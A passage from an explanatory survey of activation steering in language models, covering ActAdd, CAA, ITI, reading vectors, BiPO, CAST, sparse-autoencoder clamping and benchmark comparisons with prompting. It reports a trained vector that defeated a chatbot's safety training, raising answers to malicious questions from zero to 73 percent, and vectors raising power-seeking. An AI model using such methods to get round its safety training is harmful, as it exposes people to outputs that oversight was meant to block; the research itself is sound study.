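The same difference made the output more loving for a range of texts x. The researchers considered this stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the later layers respond to the direction.

The prompts on which the vector worked, the random-vector control and the perplexity tests support part of the representation claim by showing that later layers respond to the direction fairly consistently. The claim also requires that the model rely on that direction when nobody is steering it, which the tests leave open. None of them removed a direction to see whether the model stopped producing ordinary loving or angry text.

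Some results also fit poorly with a simple linear picture. At layer 16, the wedding effect levelled off as the coefficient grew, and subtracting the vector did not produce an opposite effect, much like the top-right vector in the maze. In another experiment, the team added only some of the vector's 1,600 entries. Turner had given this about a 75 percent chance of failing, because half of a vector generally points in a quite different direction from the whole. But wedding words increased fairly smoothly as the team included more entries, except on one prompt, where the first 70 percent worked better than the whole vector. The researchers offered a speculative explanation for the increase but did not explain the exception. They also warned that GPT-2-XL might not contain a "wedding" direction at all.

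The team's second conclusion was that these representations are composable, meaning that they can be combined without spoiling either. The evidence for this is thin. The team added a love vector at layer 6 and a wedding vector at layer 15 in the same run, and the output became more loving on one prompt and more about weddings on another. They described these tests as brief and said that combining vectors works "sometimes".

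The third claim was that steering vectors help researchers locate circuits. The only evidence for this came from the maze network, where the cheese vector had led the team to the channels that track cheese. The researchers hoped to find circuits for niceness in language models in the same way, by testing which layers a niceness vector works best in. They didn't trace any circuits in GPT-2-XL, so their experiments on that model don't support any claims about its mechanisms.

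### The claims about alignment

The team ultimately hoped to find a quick, computationally light way to change what an AI system is trying to do. The researchers found many of their contrast pairs within minutes, and according to the August preprint, the extra running time becomes a smaller share of the total as models get bigger. The page *activation addition* on the website of Gavin Leech, one of the paper's authors, calls ActAdd "the first? alignment method" that needs neither training data nor gradient descent (the question mark is in the original). The user still has to find a suitable pair, layer and coefficient. They also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't provide.

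Turner's claim about goals went much further. He thought a vector could strengthen a motive such as helpfulness if three conditions held. First, the model's weights must already contain circuitry for helpfulness. Second, some direction must engage that circuitry without disturbing the rest. Third, two inputs must exist whose activations differ mainly along that direction. Turner argued that if shard theory was right, the second condition probably held, which made the third likely too, though it was hard to know which inputs to use.

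If this worked, ten vectors that combine cleanly would give at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024, configurations of the same model, since a user could switch each one on or off. Steering might also control properties that neither fine-tuning nor prompting can. Because it leaves the weights alone, researchers could keep what they had already learned about the model's circuits.

The GPT-2-XL tests measured words, topics and sentiment, not goals, and a model can write about weddings without having a goal. The closest evidence that a vector could change a goal was again the cheese vector, which probably only kept the network from detecting the cheese. Turner endorsed a better test suggested by the researcher Tristan Hume. Researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless given a password, then check whether adding an "I can't keep secrets" vector made it reveal the secret. Turner gave a 65 percent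 chance that a competent team could make this work within eight months.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the technique might yield only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications". Even in the best case, they did not expect it to replace training from human feedback, because a vector can only engage circuitry that training has already built. They also warned that steering may bring back harmful output if safety training only makes such output unlikely, without removing the model's ability to produce it.

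### From the 2023 preprint to the 2024 paper

The August 2023 preprint, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, also reports tests of ActAdd on two models newer than GPT-2-XL. GPT-J behaved much like GPT-2-XL in the wedding tests. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the team reused the old layers and coefficients for five of its examples. The love and praise vectors worked, but the vectors for anger, the Eiffel Tower and not talking about injuries failed.

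In October 2024 the paper reappeared under its present title, which emphasizes the whole field over the one method. This version added an author, Juan Vazquez, and an argument that language models have abilities that current methods fail to bring out. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Prompting might fail to get eloquent mathematics out of it, because its training data contained none, but steering might activate both abilities at once. They did not test this, or the effect of steering on reasoning.

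They tested the earlier "Love" minus "Hate" vector on two larger models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). They claimed state-of-the-art results at making text less toxic and at turning negative film reviews positive.

To test toxicity, Turner and colleagues had the models continue 1,000 prompts likely to elicit offensive text and scored the results automatically. Steering lowered OPT's average score from 0.134 to 0.112 and LLaMA-3's from 0.114 to 0.108. The best competing method on OPT, a variant of a technique called PREADD, scored 0.122 and produced much less fluent text. But Turner and colleagues took PREADD's scores from an earlier study that sampled from all possible next words, while for ActAdd they sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 30 percent of the probability. Narrow sampling makes text more predictable and could also make it less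 toxic, so it may explain some of the gap between the two methods. The comparison with the unsteered models is more reliable, and it shows a small improvement for OPT and an even smaller one for LLaMA-3.

ActAdd's sentiment results also depend on the model. With steering, LLaMA-3 continued negative reviews positively 66.9 percent of the time, the highest figure in the paper, but it did so 41.7 percent of the time without steering. On OPT, which both methods used, another PREADD variant reached 62.4 percent and ActAdd 56.4 percent, although ActAdd's text was again more fluent. ActAdd turned positive reviews negative less often, 43.2 percent of the time on OPT, up from 17.5 percent without steering. PREADD reached 63.1 percent, and FUDGE, an older method, reached 53.2 percent with text about as fluent as ActAdd's.

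## How did later methods find and apply steering vectors?

ActAdd takes its vector from a single pair of prompts. Researchers developed several alternatives in 2023 and 2024 and first tested most of them on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Those models are now far out of date, so the scores below are of historical interest, but the procedures are still in use. For example, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) builds its vectors by subtracting averages.

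Researchers either compute the vector directly from activations or train it to produce a desired output. The methods also differ in whether finding the vector requires any understanding of what the model's parts do.

### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in December 2023, replaces the single pair with hundreds. Each pair uses one multiple-choice question with two possible answers. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the other letter. The researchers record the residual stream at the letter and average the differences over all N pairs:

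v = (1/N) × sum of [a(question, positive letter) − a(question, negative letter)]

Here a is the activation at the chosen layer. To see what the averaging does, suppose that each activation has only two numbers, the first tracking sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the second tracking formality.

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
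| 2 | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (0, 4) | (2, 1) |

The differences add up to (6, 0), so their average is (2, 0), which represents only sycophancy. Pair 2 alone would have given (2, −2), a vector that reduces formality as much as it increases sycophancy. In pair 3, the question is formal, which raises the second number for both prompts. Subtraction removes this shared formality, and averaging across the pairs cancels the formality differences that remain.

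In real data, the accidental differences never cancel this neatly. If they are independent, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 pairs leave about a tenth of what one pair has. A difference that recurs in every pair doesn't shrink at all. If the sycophantic answer were always one unit more formal, the average would be (2, 1) however many pairs there were. White had the same problem with smiles. Answer letters can also cause it, because if the sycophantic answer is usually "A", the vector partly represents "A". Rimsky and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, so they plotted the activations to check that they also separated by behaviour. That separation began about a third of the way through the layers.

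They steer the model by adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chatbot. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy, from 0.63 to 0.60.

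They also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter version. The vector for preferring immediate rewards raised the score for that behaviour from 1.65 to 4.38, but the refusal vector did not change the refusal score, which stayed at 4.62. A vector that works on multiple-choice questions may therefore have no effect in ordinary conversation, at least at the same strength.

Rimsky and colleagues concluded that CAA does little harm to general knowledge. They tested this with two-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and most vectors changed this by a few hundredths. The largest drop, to 0.57, came from subtracting the hallucination vector. Random guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting that vector removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

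### Shifting selected attention heads

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) appeared six months before CAA and also uses differences between average activations, but it adds them to a few attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) designed it to make Meta's LLaMA-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones far more accurately than the model answered the questions, which suggested that the activations contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect. The method has five steps.

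1. Join the questions to true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled examples. Run the model on each and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3 percent of the time on examples held back from training.
3. Select the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each selected head, find the direction θ from the average "false" activation to the average "true" one, and measure the standard deviation s of the activations along it.
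5. As the model writes each token, add αsθ to the selected heads' outputs.

The attention part of a layer then changes the residual stream x as follows:

new x = x + sum over heads of Q(head output + αsθ)

The matrix Q converts a head's output into a vector of the residual stream's length, and θ is zero for the heads that the researchers did not select. They chose K = 48 and α = 15, a shift of 15 standard deviations in each selected head. Because the shift is the same for every input, they can store it permanently in the model's bias terms, which are constants that each layer already adds.

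The probes were useful for choosing heads but gave poor directions for steering. Li and colleagues scored answers by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative, so a model could not score well by always replying "I have no comment". The unsteered model scored 30.5 percent. Shifting along the probes' weights raised this to 34.8 percent, while shifting along the differences between averages raised it to 42.3 percent. A probe is trained to separate the examples, and the direction that does this best may not affect later layers.

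ITI's best-known result is on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. ITI doubled Alpaca's score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, but its accuracy at picking the true answer from a list rose only from 27.8 to 31.9 percent. The researchers explicitly did not claim to understand mechanistically what the shift does inside the model.

### Principal components

In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues presented a "top-down" programme for reading concepts from activations and changing them. To find a direction for honesty, they ran a model on the same statements with instructions to be honest and with instructions to be dishonest. They subtracted the activations in pairs, as CAA does, but instead of averaging the differences, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They called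 the result a "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. In the sycophancy example, the average difference across the three pairs is (2, 0), so PCA would remove the sycophancy and return the direction of formality. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. With pair 2 reversed, the differences are (2, 1), (−2, 2) and (2, 1), which vary only along the direction (4, −1). This is mostly sycophancy with a little informality, so the plain average does better on these numbers. PCA also doesn't determine whether (4, −1) or (−4, 1) means more sycophancy, so the researchers need a few labelled examples to decide.

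A reading vector can then be added or removed in the usual way. Zou and colleagues also tried a third operation:

h + sign(h·v)v

This pushes an activation further along v in whichever direction it already leans.

Their headline result was a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, from 35.9 to 54.0 percent, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The reading vector produced only about a third of this gain, reaching 42.4 percent. The rest required "contrast vectors", which are computed separately for each question. The model processes the question twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and the difference between the resulting activations becomes the steering vector. This takes more than three times the computation of an ordinary answer.

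In another experiment, Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. A trained probe predicted pleasantness best, but adding its direction had little or no effect on the model's writing. The difference between average activations did best overall, much as Li and colleagues had found for truthfulness.

### Training the vector on whole responses

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that the activations CAA takes at the answer letter are often a poor guide to the behaviour, because the model may be about to reject that answer. In one of CAA's own questions, the user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secret. Cao and colleagues appended "(A)", the answer in favour of secrecy, and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, but the model continued, "I cannot recommend that you claim the wealth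 without telling anyone." Rimsky and colleagues had checked for this and found that the model typically justified whichever letter it was given. Cao and colleagues found frequent exceptions, especially when the answer was unethical.

Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector on complete responses. Each training example has a question, a response T that shows the target behaviour and a response O that shows the opposite. The vector starts at zero, and gradient descent adjusts it to reduce

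loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p_v(T)/p(T)) − ln(p_v(O)/p(O))])

A response has probability p without steering and p_v with the vector. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, steering changes nothing, so both ratios are 1, the expression inside σ is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the vector later doubles the probability of T and halves that of O, then with β = 1 the expression inside σ is ln 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. On a random half of the training steps, the software subtracts the vector and swaps the two responses, so that subtracting the vector comes to produce the opposite behaviour.

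GPT-4 rated the power-seeking of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat at 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 4 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. A vector trained to defeat the model's safety training raised the share of malicious questions it answered from zero to 73 percent. The researchers found that accuracy on MMLU stayed within about half a percentage point for the four personality vectors they checked, but they did not report it for the vector trained to defeat safety training. Like the results from Subramani and colleagues' trained vectors, these are mainly evidence that the vectors can control the model's output.

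### Where should the activations come from?

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, investigated whether better activations could fix the simpler methods, a question left open by Cao and colleagues' objection. They tried to make three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters mention things such as cats or coffee, adopt styles such as heavy use of emoji, refuse requests, or talk nonsense. They varied the text and the position from which they collected activations, but kept the methods for building and adding vectors the same. A response counted as a success if another model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was readable.

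| Text used to collect activations | Last token only | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source of activations for steering was the last token before the answer, when the model has read an instruction such as "answer in an emoji-heavy style" but has not started writing. Answers full of emoji were among the worst sources. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations from when the model is about to produce the behaviour.

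But some methods get good vectors from answers (0.426 in the table). Ye and colleagues argue that a model partway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emoji, so averaging over the answer includes some of the useful activations. They tested this with 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends as soon as it appears, such as giving the antonym of "big". Activations from just before "small" steered the models far better than activations from text that already contained it. They also took vectors made from instructions, questions and answers together, and removed the component along a direction found just before the behaviour. This lowered success on Google's Gemma 2 from 0.521 to 0.305, so that component accounted for much of the effect.

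Even the best activations contain irrelevant information, such as the topic of the question. Ye and colleagues therefore run the model again on the same final question and opening words of the answer, without the instruction or examples, and subtract the resulting activations. With simple averaging, this "tail subtraction" raised success on Gemma 2 to 0.863, compared with 0.601 for subtracting ordinary negative examples. On Llama 3.1, it raised success from 0.348 to 0.546.

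These success rates are higher than a user should expect, because the researchers report the best combination of layers and strength for each source. When they chose these settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the sources just before the answer still worked better than averaging over answers alone. The strongest sources all included an explicit instruction, and examples without one worked less well in the main tests, so the vectors may partly capture the model's preparation to follow an instruction.

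Researchers have not settled on which token positions to take activations from. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes them at the point where the model starts its response, while *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) averages them over the response tokens.

### Steering only when a condition holds

All the fixed vectors so far affect every prompt. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a refusal vector to a small chatbot, it refused even to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses a second vector c to decide when to steer. They obtain both vectors with PCA, the refusal vector v from refusals and compliant replies, and the condition vector c from, for example, harmful and harmless prompts. Leaving out one adjustment, the rule is

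h + αv if |h·c| / (|h||c|) > θ, and otherwise h

The fraction measures how closely the activation aligns with c, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel, and θ is a threshold. The check can happen at an earlier layer than the steering. A search over training prompts determines the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it.

CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3 to 83.3 percent on Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model with little safety training, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0 to 2.4 percent. CAST can also combine conditions, as in "refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for legal advice". Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, a restriction that might suit a health assistant.

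For Hermes 2 Pro, the search produced a rule to steer when the fraction was *below* 0.048, so the harmful prompts lined up less closely with the "harmful" vector than the harmless ones did. The vector separates the two kinds of prompt well, but a higher fraction does not mean that a prompt is more harmful.

### Clamping a feature

A trained sparse autoencoder provides a dictionary of directions that can be used for steering. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features, fewer than 300 of which were active on an average token. The training doesn't target any particular behaviour, so researchers have to search afterwards for a feature that matches the behaviour they want to steer.

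To steer, they "clamp" a feature, which means holding its activity at a chosen value. The autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so the software also adds back whatever the reconstruction missed. *AxBench* (2025) writes out the full formula, in which most terms cancel, leaving

h + (t − z)d

where d is the feature's direction, z its current activity and t the target. Clamping is therefore ordinary addition with a coefficient that adapts to the input. With a target of 5, it adds 5d if the feature is inactive and only 1d if its activity is already 4. CAA adds the same amount in both cases, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises because the result then depends on how much of the behaviour was already present.

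In the most famous example in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed activity, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to many kinds of programming error. Clamping it to three times its maximum made Claude predict an error message for correct code. Clamping it to minus five times the maximum made Claude predict what faulty code would have output without its bug. These effects matched interpretations that the researchers had formed without steering. That match is better evidence of what a feature represents than the effects of a vector chosen because it worked. But the clamped values are far outside the features' normal range, so the experiments are less informative about what the features do in ordinary use.

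### Do these methods require an account of the model's parts?

| Method | How researchers get the vector | Account of the model's parts |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | Compute an average difference | None |
| ITI | Compute average differences for heads that trained probes select | None, only a ranking of heads |
| Reading vectors | Compute a principal component | None |
| BiPO | Train it on responses | None |
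| CAST | Compute principal components and search for a threshold | None |
| SAE clamping | Take it from a trained dictionary | Partial: what one feature stands for |

Most of the methods need labelled examples and access to activations, but no hypothesis about how the model produces the behaviour. Among the first five, ITI comes closest to needing one because it identifies particular heads. But it ranks heads only by how well a probe can predict truthfulness from their outputs, so it works the same whether a head detects falsehoods, copies the result from elsewhere or does something unrelated that happens to correlate with truth. Clamping requires an interpretation of a feature, but not of the components that compute it or respond to it.

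*CircuitSteer* (2026) is an exception because it starts from a circuit. It links features in successive layers when one causally contributes to the other, keeps the links relevant to the target behaviour, and uses them to steer at several layers.

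## Does steering work better than prompting, fine-tuning or features found by interpretability?

Prompting and fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour. A prompt takes minutes to write and needs no access to activations, so a steering vector is worth using only if it works better than a good prompt or does something a prompt can't. Turner's team compared its wedding vector with typing the single word "weddings", which was a weak baseline. In later comparisons with better prompts, steering often performed worse.

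### The Gemini project

Turner led a project at Google DeepMind on steering Gemini 1.5, a family of commercial models from 2024. Turner, Mark Kurzeja and their colleagues hoped that steering vectors would make the models more truthful than prompting or fine-tuning could, and with fewer examples. They also wanted a quick way to respond to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

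CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not on Gemini 1.5. The team therefore trained its vectors with a variant of BiPO, using 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. It compared the vectors with two other methods that used the same questions. Many-example prompting puts all the questions and their correct answers into the prompt. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains small matrices and adds them to the model's weights.

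Google updated Gemini 1.5 while the project was under way, so the team ran the comparison twice. These are the accuracies on TruthfulQA, in percent:

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 75 | 75 |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 79 | 95 |
| Steering vector | 91 | 93 |
| LoRA | 92 | at least 95 |

On the first version, the vector gained 16 points, while many-example prompting gained only 4. One training step on one question raised accuracy by more than 10 points. An internal client at Google strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's messages). A vector trained only on TruthfulQA also raised one score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises made-up answers, from 25 to 56 percent. But the vectors lowered accuracy on MMLU when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

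Nearly all the promising results disappeared on the second version, and the team ended the project. Prompting reached 95 percent and the vector 92.6. Training on a single question no longer helped, the vectors made free-form answers slightly worse, and the internal client now preferred the system prompt. The HaluEval gain came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers on every question. If each question had two options, the apparent rise from 25 to 56 percent was really a fall from 75 to 44.

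The vector added 17.6 points on the second version, slightly more than on the first, but the second version could also learn more from its prompt. The team concluded in hindsight that the first version had been poor at learning from examples, so its prompted score understated what it could do, and the vector brought out some of that unused ability. In the second version, examples in the prompt could bring it out too, so the vector no longer had an advantage. On Pro, the larger model in the family, examples raised the second version's accuracy from about 83 to more than 95 percent.

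The difference between 95 and 92.6 percent could be chance, since each evaluation set had roughly 250 to 300 questions and each score therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But the team had wanted a clear win over simpler methods, and it no longer had one. It also inspected TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and judged them to be low quality, so the gains on both versions may have come from Gemini learning to spot patterns in the answer options. Turner acknowledged losing a bet on the outcome and credited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical and had predicted it better.

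The project suggests caution about older results, because steering looks best on models that use their prompts poorly. GPT-2-XL, which was not trained to follow instructions, was such a model.

### AxBench

The Gemini team mostly tested one property, while *AxBench*, a benchmark released in January 2025 by a team led from Stanford University, covers 500 concepts at a time. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answer. The concepts come from the labels of SAE features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The researchers drew a separate list of 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model.

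For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses for methods that need a contrast. Gemma then answered ten new instructions. If a method had an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best of 14 settings on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.

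A language model judges each response, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it addresses the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero, as does a response that just repeats the word "bridge" fifty times.

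| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by a trained transformation | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, by a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Activations | 0.165 |
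| Probe direction | Activations | 0.098 |

Prompting had the highest score on the benchmark by a clear margin. The researchers class LoReFT as fine-tuning because it needs training, but it leaves the original weights unchanged and edits activations at run time, so it would count as activation engineering under Turner's broad definition. The results are therefore worse for simple steering vectors than for activation engineering as a whole. The difference of averages, the approach behind CAA, scored only about a quarter as high as prompting.

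In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), three models without steering scored between 0.159 and 0.169 on 50 of the benchmark's concepts. The samples differ, but on these figures the SAE features did about as well as no steering, and the probe directions did worse.

Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to nearly 1.1 on the 9-billion-parameter one, whereas ReFT-r1 did no better on the larger model and at one layer did much worse. The task suits prompting because developers train these models to follow instructions, and "mention this topic" is an easy instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call the comparison arguably unfair for this reason, but accept that it is the one that matters for most practical uses.

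### Better training narrows the gap

In May 2025, several of the same researchers published a new way to train steering vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, call it reference-free preference steering, or RePS. Like BiPO, it uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept (T) and one without (O). Training makes the following quantity larger:

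D = (β/|T|) ln p_v(T) − (1/|O|) ln p_v(O)

Here p_v is a response's probability with the vector added, and |T| and |O| are the response lengths in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model gives T a much lower probability than O. A second term trains the model to make O more probable relative to T when the activations' positive component along the vector is removed, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

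Wu and colleagues argue that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the original model when the target responses are ones the original would hardly ever produce, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

Averaged over AxBench's four lists, vectors trained with BiPO scored 0.19 and vectors trained with RePS scored 0.72. The RePS score halves the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting. However, much of the progress came from simpler changes to training than the new objective. The plain vectors in *AxBench*, trained at a fixed strength, scored 0.026. Wu and colleagues trained such vectors with the older objective, but they varied the strength randomly and tuned the other settings carefully, and the vectors scored 0.65.

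On larger models the vectors still lost. RePS scored 1.27 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and prompting scored 1.55.

Steering beat prompting when the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this by using either a system prompt or steering to stop models from following 20 rules about their output. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the system prompt scored 0.275 for suppression and the RePS vector scored 0.734. Prompting did worse on larger models because a model that follows instructions well also obeys the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt, whereas a user can't override a vector as directly. Without that instruction from the user, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did.

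### Results from 2026

Two papers from May 2026 report steering methods that beat prompting on some of AxBench's lists. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained vector at only four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. They train the vector's strength together with its direction, so they don't have to search for a good strength afterwards.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a prompt does to activations. They ran a model on the same response twice, once after a prompt asking for some trait and once after a plain prompt, and subtracted. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token, so it is a poor imitation of a prompt. Their method lets the activation set the strength:

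h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

The direction z, the weights w and the number b come from training. The method does not change the activation where h·w + b is negative. In the most successful version, the researchers apply the method at every layer and train it to reproduce the prompted activations as closely as possible.

| Model and list of concepts | Prompting | Wu and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Heyman and Vandeputte |
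|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | – | 0.871 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 1.120 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 | – |

Steering beats prompting by about 4 percent on the two larger models. None of these models is close to the best available in late 2026, and the Gemini project suggests that a narrow lead may not hold on a better model. Heyman and Vandeputte's method also needs a working prompt to imitate, so it doesn't help with behaviour that nobody can prompt for.

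Their results on other tasks were mixed. For traits such as sycophancy, they set each method's strength so that its text was as coherent as prompted text. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the difference of averages then scored 28.9 out of 100 for showing the trait, prompting scored 91.5 and their best method about 96. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9 percent of instructions about format, such as writing a set number of sections, with their best method and 85.7 percent with prompting. A single direction can be made stronger or weaker, but there is no obvious way to specify "three sections" with it. Using a prompt and steering together raised the figure to 93.1 percent.

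AxBench scores also leave out most of the damage that steering can do. Bao and colleagues gave steered models short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5 32B solved 97 percent of the arithmetic problems normally, 93.4 percent when a prompt also asked it to bring in a concept, 79.2 percent with the four-token vector, and 6.9 percent with a trained vector applied at every token. The every-token vectors had scored 0.98 on AxBench, not far below prompting, because bringing in an irrelevant concept often does less harm to an open-ended answer than to a calculation.

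Steering does worse under a stricter standard, even on AxBench's own ratings. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* counted only settings whose fluency and instruction ratings passed a minimum. When that minimum rose above 1.2 out of 2, the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most.

### Does interpretability find better directions?

One might expect an interpretable direction to steer better than one found by an optimiser. The most famous example of steering with an interpretable direction is a 24-hour public demonstration in May 2024, which let people talk to Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog.

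In its announcement *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic distinguished feature steering from fine-tuning and from a system prompt telling Claude to pretend. It argued that finding and changing such features gave it more confidence that it was beginning to understand the model. This argument concerned understanding, and feature steering remained untested as a method of control. Anthropic reported no comparison with a prompt, and the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge even where it was irrelevant.

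AxBench's low score for SAE features was therefore disappointing, and several researchers have argued that the problem was how the benchmark chose and labelled them. Its labels came from an automatic system that describes the texts that activate a feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that influence the output, and few features do both well. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Turning it up has no useful effect, and at high strength the model writes "school school school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer makes the model write about hair, although the texts that activate it are not particularly about hair.

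To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens whose scores a feature's direction raises most when they apply the model's output weights to it directly. They then turn the feature up strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and see whether those tokens become likely. If the best-placed of them has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

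(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value without the intervention. This takes a single run per feature and no examples of the concept.

On one of AxBench's concept lists for Gemma 2 9B, features that passed this test scored 0.546, up from the 0.191 that *AxBench* reported. On the other list, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.470. But Arad and colleagues' features scored 0.293 and 0.387 even without the filter, so most of the gain on the second list came from other differences in procedure. The filter also favors features in the comparison with prompting. Each concept belongs to one feature, so discarding a weak feature removes a hard concept from the average, while prompting's score of 1.075 covers all 500 concepts.

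Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere, they labelled it "baseball". They then steered with the 50 best matches from each site. These features performed about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but still worse than prompting. Most of the improvement remained when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped a test of the features' effects on output, so in these cases an accurate label for what activates a feature was also a fair guide to what the feature does. However, their procedure finds concepts that a dictionary can steer well, while a user usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for checking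 labels than for running a product.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features that correlate best with a behaviour is also not enough. In its experiments across several methods and tasks, features not chosen this way often steered comparably well if they pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe.

### Comparing the tools with one another

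Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested a wider range of interpretability tools, including the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies a model's output weights to an activation from a middle layer, which gives a score for every token as if the model had stopped there. The tuned lens does the same, but first applies a trained correction to the activation. To steer with either lens, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score of a token such as "yoga" above all the others and converted the altered scores back into an activation.

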